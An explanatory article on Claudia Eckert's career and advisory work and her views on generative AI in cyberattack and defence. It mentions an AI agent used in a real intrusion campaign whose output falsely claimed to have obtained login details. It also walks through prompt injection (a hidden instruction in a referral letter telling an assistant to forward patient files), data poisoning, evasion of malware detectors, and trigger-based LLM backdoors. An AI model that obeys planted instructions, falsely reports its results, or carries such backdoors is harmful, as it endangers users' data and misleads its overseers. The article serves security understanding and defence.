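# Claudia Eckert's views on AI, cybersecurity and digital sovereignty

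## Eckert's career and advisory roles

Claudia Eckert is a German computer scientist who works on the security of computer systems. She founded the Fraunhofer Institute for Applied and Integrated Security (AISEC) near Munich, directed it until the autumn of 2026, and held a chair in IT security at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Since July 2025 she has been president of acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, which advises government and the public on technology. She also sits on several bodies that advise the German government on cybersecurity and AI. For one of them, she was the main author of a June 2025 paper on what generative AI means for cybersecurity.

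### From project group to institute

Eckert took her doctorate at TUM in 1993 with a dissertation on building secure distributed systems, whose parts run on many connected computers. After a professorship in Bremen, she went to Darmstadt in 2001, where she held the university's chair in IT security and headed the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology (SIT). She moved to TUM in 2008. Her research there included using machine learning to detect malicious software and studying how attackers can fool or corrupt the detectors. She co-wrote a paper on such attacks in 2015.

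AISEC began in 2009 as a project group of the Darmstadt institute. According to Fraunhofer AISEC, it became a separate research institution in July 2011 and an independent institute in December 2013. Branches in Berlin and Weiden followed, and in 2019 the headquarters moved to the research campus at Garching. About 260 people now work at the institute, on everything from chips and embedded systems (the small computers inside cars and machines) to operating systems, apps and cloud services. Its parent body, the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, is a large German organisation for applied research, with 75 institutes and an annual budget of €3.6 billion, of which €3.1 billion comes from contract research for companies and public clients.

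For most of this time Eckert ran both the institute and the university chair. In *Das ganze Innovations-Ökosystem braucht einen Ruck*, a February 2026 interview with *Akademie Aktuell*, the magazine of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities, she said the two benefited each other. The chair did the more basic research and interested students in working at the institute later, and teaching drew on what the institute learned. She described acatech as different because its work covers all of engineering and consists mainly of advising politicians and the public.

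The search for a successor to Eckert was public by 12 August 2025, six weeks after she took office at acatech. TUM's *Full Professor in »Software & System Security«* (2025) advertised a professorship combined with the post of AISEC director. According to the 22 October 2026 entry in Fraunhofer AISEC's *Press Releases*, Franziska Boenisch has directed the institute since 1 October, and Georg Sigl, a director since 2010, has become managing director, Eckert's former post. Boenisch's field is closer to AI than to classical IT security. She works on trustworthy machine learning and data protection, according to CISPA (2025), the information security centre where she had been on the faculty since 2023.

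Eckert's present position at TUM is less clear. In February 2026 she still held her chair. AISEC's October announcement lists Boenisch as holder of the Chair of Software and Systems Security, but the institute's general description of itself lists her as holder of the Chair for IT Security, which was the name of Eckert's chair. Most likely, the chair has passed to Boenisch and been renamed. Neither text mentions a new title for Eckert. German professors usually keep the title of professor when they give up a chair, so "TUM professor" may well still be right, but "holder of the chair for IT security" probably is not.

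### The advisory bodies

The academy acatech has two presidents, one from science and one from industry, and Eckert is the one from science. She became a member in 2010 and joined the executive board in 2014. TUM's *Claudia Eckert becomes President of the National Academy of Science and Engineering* (2025) reported that the board elected her unanimously. She succeeded Jan Wörner on 1 July 2025. Her first counterpart from industry was Thomas Weber. Siegfried Russwurm, a former member of the Siemens executive board and former president of the Federation of German Industries, succeeded Weber on 1 April 2026. According to Russwurm in acatech (2026), the academy has more than 700 members, and more than 100 companies and research organisations belong to its senate.

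The acatech presidency carries weight because the academy has a formal mandate. The federal government and the state of Bavaria have both charged it with giving them independent, science-based advice, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *acatech Executive Committee elects Claudia Eckert as President*. The academy has no decision-making power, but it has regular access to ministers. Two of the bodies in which Eckert deals with AI policy come with the presidency or depend on the academy's staff.

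The first of these is Plattform Lernende Systeme, a national platform on which researchers and companies discuss AI. Its working groups cover subjects such as business models and IT security, and a steering committee appointed by the research ministry decides what the platform works on. Eckert is co-chair and led the meeting of 22 June 2026 in Berlin. According to the platform, the members discussed the government's new AI roadmap with the research minister, Dorothee Bär. In her recorded contribution, Eckert pointed to the roadmap's detailed structure and asked the government to consider early how the individual measures depend on one another.

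acatech also coordinates the Strategiekreis für Technologie und Innovation, a strategy circle that advises the present federal government. Eckert told Akademie Aktuell that its purpose is a common understanding between scientists, companies and politicians, who work to very different clocks. Politicians think in legislative terms, she said, and nobody develops a fusion power plant in four years; it takes 30 or 40. The circle therefore leaves the detailed work to small groups, on defence or AI for example, which are supposed to come back with concrete proposals.

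Eckert's longest-standing platform for her views on cybersecurity, which predates her acatech presidency, is the scientific working group of the National Cyber Security Council. The council brings together senior people from the federal government, the states and business to advise the government on strategy. The working group has supported it since October 2018 under the joint leadership of the interior and research ministries, according to *Scientific Working Group of the National Cybersecurity Council*, a page by KASTEL, the security research centre in Karlsruhe. The group's main product is the *Impulspapier*, a short paper in which researchers set out a problem and recommend what the state should do. ATHENE's *Impulse papers from the Scientific Working Group on National Cyber Security* (2021) lists early ones on technological sovereignty (2019), security and machine learning (2020) and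 the security of connected devices (2020). Eckert was the main author of the 2022 update on sovereignty and of the June 2025 paper, "Generative Künstliche Intelligenz und ihre Auswirkungen auf die Cybersicherheit".

The 2022 update partly shows how much of this advice becomes policy, because in it the Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe des Nationalen Cyber-Sicherheitsrats (2022) compared its 2019 recommendations with what had happened since. The recommendations covered four areas: developing key technologies, building up the ability to assess technology, regulating its use where security is critical, and shaping future technologies. The group reported important first steps in the first and last areas, including programmes for trustworthy electronics, quantum computing and 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. It listed no comparable progress on assessment or regulation, and it called for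 both again with more urgency. The state had therefore acted mostly where the group had advised it to fund research. This is weak evidence of the group's influence, since a ministry that already wanted a quantum programme would have started one anyway.

The Cyberagentur, which commissions research on cybersecurity, is a company of the federal government, according to Cyberagentur's *Supervisory Board*. Its scientific advisory board is an honorary body. Cyberagentur's *Scientific Advisory Board* lists members including the president of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), two generals, the head of the agency that develops digital tools for the security services, and university researchers. According to Cyberagentur's *Claudia Eckert elected new President of acatech*, Eckert's role is to critically evaluate research ideas, particularly those that might matter for security in the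 more distant future. This gives her early influence over which questions get public money, though little of that influence is publicly recorded.

She has also held other advisory roles, including seats on the Bavarian AI Council and the board of trustees of the Volkswagen Foundation. TUM's *Claudia Eckert joins Council of Cyber Experts* reports that she joined a committee set up by a security cluster in Bonn and modeled on Germany's council of economic advisers. The committee was meant to produce an annual report on the state of IT security in Germany.

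### Which statements are hers

Eckert's signed articles and interviews express her own opinion, but not all of the many texts connected with her offices do. The February 2026 interview is the most useful recent one, because she answers alone and at length on innovation policy, resilience and defence research. Articles she wrote for Fraunhofer AISEC's cybersecurity blog also count. The blog names the writer of each article, and most are by other researchers. Her statement on her election to the acatech presidency is also her own, but it appears almost word for word in both the TUM and AISEC releases, so it counts as one piece of evidence.

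Eckert and Nicolas Müller, an AISEC researcher, gave a joint interview about ChatGPT in 2023, and its answers should be attributed to both unless the text names the speaker. The same applies to the foreword to AISEC's annual report for 2024, which Eckert and Sigl both signed, according to Fraunhofer AISEC.

The June 2025 paper presents the views of seven members of the working group. As its main author, Eckert had more influence on it than anyone else, and she put her name to every recommendation. But group papers involve compromise, so a given sentence may be milder or sharper than what she would have written alone. A view can be attributed to her more confidently when she has also expressed it on her own. For example, the working group made resilience a priority in 2022, and she argued for it at length in the 2026 interview.

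Statements on unsigned AISEC pages are the institute's. On 1 September 2026, for instance, AISEC announced that advances in agentic AI, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps on their own, were making it easier for attackers to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Eckert was still in charge then and presumably agreed, but the sentence is not a quotation from her. Her agreement can't be presumed for pages published since 1 October 2026, when she was no longer in charge. Reports of meetings need similar care. Eckert chaired the June 2026 meeting of the Plattform Lernende Systeme steering committee, but the warning about agentic attacks came from Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi of the Technical University of Darmstadt.

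While Eckert ran AISEC, she also recommended that the state expand a kind of work her own staff did. The working group has repeatedly called for more testing laboratories and for certification of critical hardware and software, and AISEC tests hardware for others. In June 2026, AISEC became an official security testing partner of OpenTitan, a project that develops an openly documented security chip. This interest is not an argument against the recommendation, and it is hard to see who could judge testing methods without having practised them, but it is a reason to look for support from people who do not run laboratories.

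### Language models, open and closed

Generative AI refers to systems that produce new text, images, sound or program code. The most important kind for Eckert's arguments is the large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. In rough outline, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then receives a stretch of tokens and calculates how probable each possible next token is. If it gives too low a probability to the token that actually came next, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. After many repetitions, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, including a computer program.

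To write an answer, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers usually train the model again on sample answers and ratings so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true or a piece of code is safe. Any such check has to come from further training, other software or a person.

Models differ in how much their developers release. The developer of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, keeps the parameters on its own or a partner's servers, and customers send requests over the internet. The provider can block abuse, change the model or withdraw it, and it receives whatever data customers type in. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models, publishes the parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model in-house and train it further, including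 to remove its refusals, and no one can recall downloaded copies. The training data often remain secret, however. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, so outsiders can examine what went into it and, with enough computing power, repeat the training. People in the industry often say "open source" when they mean only open-weight.

### Digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, company or person to choose, control and replace the digital technology they depend on. The Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe des Nationalen Cyber-Sicherheitsrats uses the term "technological sovereignty" in its papers, and in 2022 it described acting in a sovereign way as acting independently and with self-determination. In the same paper, the group ruled out self-sufficiency and said protectionism was not the aim. It wrote that neither Germany nor Europe has the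 money or resources to develop and produce all its own information technology, and that Germany will continue to need components and services from outside Europe.

Digital sovereignty is a matter of degree. A country can make some critical technologies itself, keep the ability to modify others, and have enough expertise to judge the risks of what it buys. A hospital that uses a closed American language model has chosen its technology, but has very little control over it and may find it hard to replace. If the hospital ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it would keep patient data in the building and could continue working if the developer withdrew from the market. It still could not inspect the training data or train a successor.

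## AI as a tool for cyberattack and defence

### The 2023 interview on ChatGPT

In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, an interviewer asked Eckert and Nicolas Müller whether it would become a favourite tool of hackers with little technical knowledge. They answered that such people had long been able to find collections of exploits online, which are programs that take advantage of a known weakness in software, and run them without understanding them. Unlike those collections, ChatGPT could answer an attacker's questions. *ChatGPT — the hot new tool for hackers?*, Fraunhofer AISEC's English version of the joint interview, says the chatbot might to some extent become a "virtual consultant" for preparing attacks. Experts would mainly save time, they said, because ChatGPT answers a specific question faster than a search engine and supplies code to match, but experts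 would still have to be able to check its answers quickly.

Bayern Innovativ's *ChatGPT*, an English version on the site that first published the interview, names the speakers of two of the statements. In it, Müller gives the institute's view that ChatGPT is a serious threat to cybersecurity, and Eckert warns that it could open the world of cyberattacks to a wider group of users. The two translations also differ on whether simple AI-written phishing emails and ransomware code had already been "detected", which suggests real attacks, or only "demonstrated".

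Eckert and Müller said that ChatGPT completes sentences very well but cannot combine knowledge from different fields the way a person can. Its answers are based on word statistics and involve no human understanding, so it often invents things and will continue to do so. They expected later versions to give better answers, and pointed out that users could get around the built-in refusals with clever wording.

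The expectation of rapid improvement was sound, but not everyone shared it. In 2024 Claudia Plattner, president of the BSI, still assumed that language models would see no significant breakthroughs in the near future, according to heise online's *BSI*. The supposed inability to connect knowledge has not lasted. By November 2026 the BSI was reporting that AI agents combine several weaknesses into new routes of attack, which is hard to do without connecting pieces of technical knowledge.

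Models still invent answers, but this hinders attackers less than one might have thought in 2023. An agent can try an exploit, discard it if it fails and write another, and the attacker loses little from the failed attempts. A defender who acts on an invented answer, however, may shut down a healthy system.

### Two kinds of large-scale risk

In its June 2025 paper, the Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe Nationaler Cyber-Sicherheitsrat (2025) sorted the risks of generative AI into three categories. One covers risks to people and organisations that use language models, such as prompt injection and data poisoning. The other two cover attackers' use of AI as a tool, and the working group considered these central to cybersecurity on a large scale.

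The first of the two is the AI-generated attack campaign. Generative AI can write malicious software for people who lack the skill to write it themselves. This software might also change its own features as it spreads, so defences that look for a known pattern would miss it. AI can produce deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images of real people) and launch broad phishing campaigns that use public information about the victims. It can also create and spread disinformation, which damages public trust and elections as well as harming individual victims.

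The most ambitious scenario in this category involves a hierarchy of agents. One would specialise in reconnaissance, another in analysing weaknesses and another in developing the attack. Together they might exploit technical flaws, deceive employees or manipulate business processes. The group also expected agents to operate security professionals' existing testing tools and to change their approach during an attack.

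The remaining category is AI-assisted preparation, in which people still carry out the attack. A model trained to find weaknesses for a security team can also find them for an attacker. Language models are also good at combining scattered public information, so an attacker with little expertise could obtain a usable picture of a target. The working group wrote that the frequency and impact of attacks would increase drastically.

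The categories overlap, since both include searching for weaknesses. They differ in how much of the work a person still does. The paper gives no probabilities or dates and cites no incidents as evidence, so readers can judge it only in broad terms against what happened later.

### What happened next

Something close to the agent scenario occurred within months. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. It said that a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Claude's output sometimes wrongly indicated that it had obtained working login details. Eckert and Müller had described this flaw, but it did not stop the attackers.

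*Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), a May 2026 letter in the German parliament's lobby register, cites evaluations by the British AI Security Institute in which specialised models, including Anthropic's Mythos, carried out complex, multi-stage attacks on company networks without human help. The letter was written to press for European action, but it reports tests of a capability that the working group had described only as a possibility a year earlier.

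At a press briefing in May 2026, Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin described a phishing experiment in which AI-personalised emails nearly tripled the share of people who clicked on a link (Science Media Center Germany, *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit?*, 2026). Not all of them would have gone on to enter their personal data. But Rieck's team used open-weight models on its own computers, and an attacker could do the same with no provider to stop it.

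The BSI changed its assessment during 2026, and in the summer it issued a security advisory on AI. Dresden Institute for Data Protection's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes the BSI as saying that AI "significantly reduces the effort, time required, and barriers to entry" for attacks. According to the advisory, more weaknesses are coming to light and the time between discovery and exploitation is shrinking, so that attackers can even exploit a flaw before defenders know of it. *AI Is Making Cyberattacks Faster and Cheaper* (2026), by the security company famesystems, summarises the advisory as a shift in the balance towards attackers.

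In November BSI raised its rating of the IT security situation in Germany from "tense" to "tense to critical". BSI's *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, attributes the change to developments in AI and to attacks that exploit weaknesses in software. BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026) reports that these attacks rose by 48% and scans for vulnerable systems by 57%, while the number of new malware variants sent by email fell by 20%. The agency wrote that AI agents had proved to be a powerful part of attackers' infrastructure, able to find a weakness and develop the exploit for it in one go.

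These figures do not show how much of the increase is due to AI. The agency counts scans using a decoy computer that attackers probe, and a probe from an AI agent can look just like one from an ordinary script. Attackers had also been moving towards exploitation for several years. The summary names no attack that AI carried out. The BSI's view that AI drives the change is a judgement, though it deserves weight because the agency sees far more of the German situation than most.

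The June 2025 paper was broadly right about the direction of change. The 2023 interview was largely about phishing and simple malware, and similar campaigns also make up much of the 2025 list. But the sharpest change since then has been in finding and exploiting software flaws, where the working group was undecided about what AI could do.

### How well AI finds software flaws

In its first recommendation, the working group wrote that generative AI was "nachweislich begrenzt" (demonstrably limited) at finding software weaknesses by static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. Eckert and her co-authors attributed this limit to weak reasoning, particularly about cause and effect, and expected progress in reasoning to directly affect the search for flaws. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they wrote that generative AI combined with conventional code analysis can uncover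 potential weaknesses that conventional methods miss.

At the Science Media Center Germany briefing, Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy presented a benchmark that shows how fast AI models improved at exploiting software flaws. Holz and his colleagues, working with two American universities and with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, built about 900 tasks from real software. Most involve ordinary programs, but some involve the Chrome browser or the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. In each task, the model receives an input that crashes the program and must produce a complete exploit to prove that the crash is a real security problem. A person needs days or weeks to do this for a browser or a kernel.

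Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in about 160 tasks (roughly 18%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in about 120 (roughly 13%), each within two hours and without human help. Older models solved none. The models had more trouble when the researchers switched on additional protective mechanisms, so conventional hardening still had some effect. These results date from May 2026, and newer models have since come out.

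The benchmark begins with a known crash, so it measures exploitation and provides little evidence about static analysis. The BSI report does cover discovery, and the agency found that powerful models now find and exploit new weaknesses in the shortest possible time. It no longer matters much whether a model could do this by reading code alone, because an agent can also run the code and test its guess. The 2025 sentence is out of date as a guide to what AI can contribute to finding flaws. The reason Eckert and her co-authors gave for the limit has proved more accurate, since they expected stronger reasoning to remove it.

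### Using AI for defence

The working group devoted at least as much of the paper to defence as to attack. It saw generative AI as useful for anticipating and responding to attacks, helping security staff, and improving software.

AI would respond to attacks by searching very large amounts of data for anomalies as they occur and tracing an intrusion back to the weakness that allowed it. It would also predict an attacker's likely routes so that staff can strengthen those points first. The working group noted that nobody was yet using AI to devise attacks and countermeasures on its own for this purpose. Models have since produced exploits in Holz's benchmark, which shows that AI can devise the attacks.

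In the most far-reaching version, the AI also starts countermeasures without waiting for a person. This saves time, which matters more as attacks get faster. Eckert and her co-authors set two conditions for this. People must be able to trace why the system acted, and its decisions must rest on curated, high-quality data. They also warned that AI could not yet distinguish causes from correlations well enough, and said this needed basic research.

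If a hospital server sends out an unusual amount of data one night, the cause could be a theft or a new backup schedule. A system that has only learned that large transfers often accompany thefts might cut the server off, and if the transfer was a backup, the defence itself would have disrupted the hospital. If staff can trace the decision, they can at least reverse it quickly and correct the system. But the conditions can also delay the response, and a check that takes an hour is of no use against an intrusion that takes minutes. The paper does not settle how much delay is acceptable, or which countermeasures are harmless enough for a machine to take alone.

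AI assistance for security staff is less dramatic and probably easier to introduce. AI can go through log files, which are records of computer activity, and flag unusual behaviour. It can also keep track of known weaknesses, help to fix them, and document compliance with EU security law. The working group hoped this would ease the shortage of skilled staff, but it also saw that the assistant could become a danger. It might recommend unsafe settings because someone had manipulated it or because it hallucinated. Attackers could also obtain the results of regular security scans, which reveal an organisation's weak points.

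Eckert and her co-authors wanted AI to warn developers and suggest safer alternatives while they were still writing code. They also wanted companies that buy software, often in a form that only machines can read, to be able to use AI to search it for patterns resembling known flaws. At the Science Media Center Germany briefing, Rieck said that AI does not put the flaws into existing software, and that each one found is potentially one fewer. AI's ability to write exploits can also help defenders separate real security problems from false alarms. This partly addresses the problem of invented results, because defenders can test a report that comes with a working exploit.

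Because the assistant itself might fail, the paper's second recommendation is that the state urgently invest in dedicated, trustworthy security tools based on generative AI, in all three areas of use. Such tools would reduce dependence on outside suppliers, and their users would control them. The case for this is strong where a tool has access to all of an organisation's logs and open weaknesses. As with the testing laboratories, AISEC does such work itself. Fraunhofer AISEC's *GenAI* describes AIgenCY, a research project on AI and cybersecurity that the federal research ministry funds.

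A tool that its owners control can still be too weak for the job. Holz's team tried several open models, and only GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could produce any exploits automatically. Models from the French company Mistral, whose work the June 2025 paper presents as a European success, solved none of the tasks. A defender who relies on such a model would miss flaws that an attacker with a better one can exploit. Holz thought open models might catch up within three to six months. If they do, both defenders and attackers will be able to run capable models on their own computers.

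On 1 September 2026 Fraunhofer AISEC gave its warning about agentic AI as the reason for joining the seL4 Foundation. seL4 is a microkernel, a minimal operating system core, and its developers have proved mathematically that its code does what its specification requires. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel has no programming errors for an attacker's AI to find, so this defence does not depend on having a better model than the attacker. The institute is studying seL4 as a basis for secure systems, initially for virtual machines and for confidential computing, which protects data during processing. Most software is far too large for such proofs, so the method can protect the core of a system but not everything that runs on top of it.

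### Can defence make attacks unprofitable?

In its June 2025 paper, the working group wrote that AI-based defence might destroy attackers' business models in the medium to long term, because an effective campaign would cost clearly more than it could be expected to earn. The paper's conclusion is slightly more cautious, referring to destroying these business models "or at least" substantially impairing them.

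Suppose a criminal group spends €10,000 on a campaign against 1,000 companies, and one company in 100 pays a ransom of €20,000. The group takes in €200,000. To make the campaign lose money, defenders would have to reduce the success rate to less than one in 2,000. If AI cut the cost of the campaign to €1,000, they would have to reduce it to less than one in 20,000. The claim therefore depends on whether better defence lowers the success rate faster than AI lowers the cost of attacks.

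So far, cheaper attacks have had the advantage over defence. The BSI advisory describes falling costs for attackers, and the BSI annual report notes a sharp rise in the ransom paid per case, both of which make crime more profitable. The same report found that resilience was improving only slowly and that many organisations overestimated their own. Criminals mostly choose their victims by how vulnerable they are, so a well-protected company may only divert them to another, and the criminal business as a whole suffers only if protection becomes common. Eckert and her co-authors seem to have had this in mind when they wrote of reducing risks "in der Fläche" (across the board).

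The working group reasoned that AI attack tools build on weaknesses that are already public, so finding and closing these automatically would block large classes of attack. That premise has weakened since 2025, because AI now finds new weaknesses as well. There is also little time to fix published ones. *Alltagsgeräte im Visier*, a report by the news agency dpa on the BSI's findings, puts the average time before criminals exploit a new flaw at eight days. A hospital or small manufacturer that installs updates once a month will often be too late, however good the AI that found the flaw.

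Defenders would also have to afford all this. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen suggested at the May briefing that every company might have to run the most expensive model for a few months to find its own flaws before that model became available to everyone. Costs would then rise for all sides. A large bank could bear them more easily than a firm with 50 employees, and the paper is meant to help small firms in particular. Shared services or public funding might close the gap, which is an argument for the second recommendation.

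Rieck was more optimistic about the longer run. He thought attackers had the advantage for the time being, though not a huge one. Defenders would have to get through a wave of newly found weaknesses, after which systems would probably be more secure. The working group hoped for much the same, and the bad figures for 2026 are consistent with this view, since the wave of discoveries would come first. But systems will become more secure only if companies install the fixes and new software adds flaws more slowly than AI removes old ones. The second condition is far from certain, because AI is writing more and more code.

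Even if all of this works out, the argument applies only to attackers who want money. An intelligence service that steals designs or prepares sabotage does not need to make a profit, and neither does a disinformation campaign. Such attackers are a growing part of the problem in Germany. *Angriffe auf die deutsche Wirtschaft* (2026), by the digital industry association Bitkom, put the damage from data theft, industrial espionage and sabotage at more than €211 billion, three quarters of it from cyberattacks. More than a third of the affected companies could trace an attack to a foreign intelligence service, compared with 7% in 2023. Higher costs may force a state to choose its targets more carefully, but they will not stop it from attacking.

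## Attacks on machine learning, and how AI should be tested and regulated

Attackers can target AI systems as well as use them. A company that uses a language model to read its mail or monitor its network has added software that outsiders can manipulate, often without changing any code, because a trained model's behaviour depends on its training data and its current input.

### Four ways to corrupt a learning system

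In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. Some spam filters learn from the messages that users mark as spam or harmless, so anyone with an account can feed them false examples. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input and leaves the model unchanged. For example, the attacker modifies a malicious file, without affecting what it does, until the detector classifies it as harmless.

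Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any attached documents as one sequence of tokens. Suppose a hospital's assistant summarises referral letters and can also send email. A letter might contain an instruction, in white type, to forward the patient's file to an outside address. The model cannot reliably distinguish that instruction from one given by the hospital.

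An inference attack tries to reveal information in a model's training data. If a model trained on patient records can complete a sentence about a named patient with the right diagnosis, anyone who can query the model can learn that diagnosis.

Prompt injection, inference and poisoning fall into the user-risk category of the June 2025 paper by the Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe Nationaler Cyber-Sicherheitsrat. This category draws on a list of the ten main risks of language model applications compiled by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The user-risk category also includes third-party datasets, pre-trained models and plug-ins that allow unwanted access. Some of the risks arise without an attacker, such as when employees type company secrets into a chatbot or copy faulty program code from it without checking.

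Just before this list, Eckert and her co-authors set aside the deliberate manipulation of AI systems. They called the potential damage foreseeable and very critical, but wrote that research and development had been dealing with such manipulation for some time. The exclusion is inconsistent, since prompt injection and poisoning are deliberate manipulation and appear a few lines later. It was still a fair choice in a short paper for politicians, though a politician might wrongly conclude that researchers have solved the problem.

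### Eckert's co-authored research

A small example shows how a few false labels can do harm. Suppose a detector counts suspicious keywords in PDF files. It learns from six harmless files, with counts of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and six malicious ones, with counts of 8, 8, 10, 10, 12 and 12. The averages are 2 and 10, and the detector sets its boundary halfway between them, at 6, and treats any file above it as malicious.

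Now an attacker gets the two malicious files with a count of 8 into the training data labelled "harmless". The average of the files labelled harmless rises to 28/8 = 3.5, the average of the remaining malicious ones rises to 44/4 = 11, and the boundary moves to 7.25. A new malicious file with seven keywords, which the detector would have caught before, gets through. The effect depends on which files are mislabelled as well as how many. If the attacker had mislabelled the two files with a count of 12 instead, the boundary would have moved only to 6.75 and the detector would still have caught the new file.

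Eckert and five other researchers studied how an attacker could choose which training labels to flip in order to mislead support vector machines, classifiers that look for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) reports this work, which was done several years before the paper's date. On one artificial dataset with 200 training examples, flipping 20 well-chosen labels raised the error rate on new data from 2.5% to 21.75%. On real datasets, flipping a fifth of the labels could raise the error rate to almost 50%, about the same as guessing, while random flips hardly reached 30%. These figures describe the worst case, because the simulated attacker had complete knowledge of the training data and the learning method.

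Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, turned to real PDF files, 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless. They described each file by how often each of 114 keywords occurred in it. They then trained detectors on 300 files, tested them on 5,000 others, and repeated this with five random draws. Feature selection means choosing which keywords the detector should look at. One common method, LASSO, finds a weight w for each keyword by minimising

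average of ½(f(x) − y)² + λ · Σ|w|

The first part measures how far the prediction f(x) is from the correct label y. The second part is a penalty on the weights, and λ sets how strong it is. The penalty pushes the weights of less useful keywords to exactly zero, so the method drops those keywords.

The attacker in this experiment could add files to the training set and choose their keyword counts. A program worked out which changes to the counts would raise the detector's error, retrained the detector and repeated both steps. When less than 5% of the files were poisoned (about 15 added to the original 300), the keywords LASSO selected overlapped with its original selection hardly more than a random selection would. Two random selections of 30 keywords out of 114 share about eight. When 20% of the files were poisoned (75 files), the error rate rose from 2% to 20%. Ridge regression, a related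 method that spreads its weights over more keywords, was affected slightly less.

Two results from Xiao and colleagues have held up well. Attackers who had only files similar to the training data did about as much damage as those who knew everything, so keeping the training set secret offered little protection. LASSO deserved its reputation for robustness to random errors, which partly cancel out, but it was vulnerable to an attacker's errors because they all push the same way.

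Eckert also worked on ways to evade malware detectors. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network that detected malware from a program's raw bytes. They changed less than 1% of the bytes the network received, without affecting what the programs did, and 60% of the malware samples got past it. Random bytes had little effect. Their network was trained on fewer files than the original version, which may have made it easier to fool.

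Eckert is fifth of six authors on the two poisoning papers and sixth of seven on the evasion paper, so the papers are better evidence of what her group worked on than of what she contributed. But Eckert, the working group's main author, had been publishing on the manipulation of AI for about ten years when the group called it an established field.

### The same attacks on language models

The poisoning papers are now out of date, because a language model learns from so much text that almost no one could poison 5% of it. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, an attacker would have to supply 13 billion.

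Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, so that the model would produce nonsense when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise.

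The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The working group had called the ability of language models to learn from a few examples "Fluch und Segen" (a curse and a blessing) because it also allows manipulation. The result of Souly and colleagues fits that remark well.

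Gibberish is little more than a nuisance, but the researchers also tested a more harmful attack during fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model to a task. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the training data. In another test, with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The leading models of 2026 are much larger than those in the study and go through more rounds of training, so 250 documents may not be enough to plant a useful backdoor in one of them. Relying on that would be unwise, because an attacker who can publish 250 web pages can probably publish ten times as many.

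Defences against manipulated prompts are not reliable either. Fraunhofer AISEC lists several that the large providers use, including word filters, separate checks on inputs and outputs, and training a model to judge its own answers, but concludes that no system is completely secure. It cites studies in which targeted attacks on leading models succeeded in up to 100% of cases. The 100% figure is the worst result, and an ordinary attacker will do less well, but as with exploits, an attacker loses little from failed attempts.

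Opinion has changed most on inference. In a 2015 footnote, Xiao and colleagues called privacy attacks on machine learning "very speculative" and said they mentioned them only for completeness. By 2021, Nicholas Carlini, who later worked on the 250-document study, and others had got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce names and phone numbers from its training data. In 2025, Eckert and her co-authors listed inference as an ordinary risk of using a chatbot.

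### Testing, certification and proof

The working group wants "trustworthy AI", which it defines as AI that is robust, preserves privacy, is transparent and traceable, and does not discriminate. Robustness covers poisoning, evasion and prompt injection, and privacy covers inference attacks. The list omits truthfulness, although the same paper calls hallucination a central challenge for trustworthiness. The definition also sets no thresholds, so a buyer cannot tell from it whether a detector that misses 5% of altered files is robust. Somebody first has to devise a test and set a pass mark.

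The paper's third recommendation is that the state should have researchers develop catalogues of criteria, certification schemes and automated tests. These should cover the model and everything else needed to train and run it, including the training data, interfaces, cloud platforms and end devices.

One element is adversarial testing. Companies already hire specialists to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and Eckert and her co-authors want to extend such penetration tests to AI. For example, the testers would try to manipulate the hospital's assistant with prepared letters before a real attacker does.

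A single test soon goes out of date because providers update their models and users adapt them. The working group therefore wants continuous certification, in which automated tests renew the evidence after each change. For the hospital, this would mean rerunning the whole set of prepared letters on each new model version. This is sensible, but the certificate is only as good as the set of tests. Attackers can study a fixed set, so somebody has to keep adding to it.

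The tests can also miss backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input, and a tester who does not know the trigger will probably never type it. Records of where the training data came from could help, though 250 documents are easy to overlook in a collection taken from the public web. They are easier to find in a small, curated collection, which is one argument for the specialised models the working group favours.

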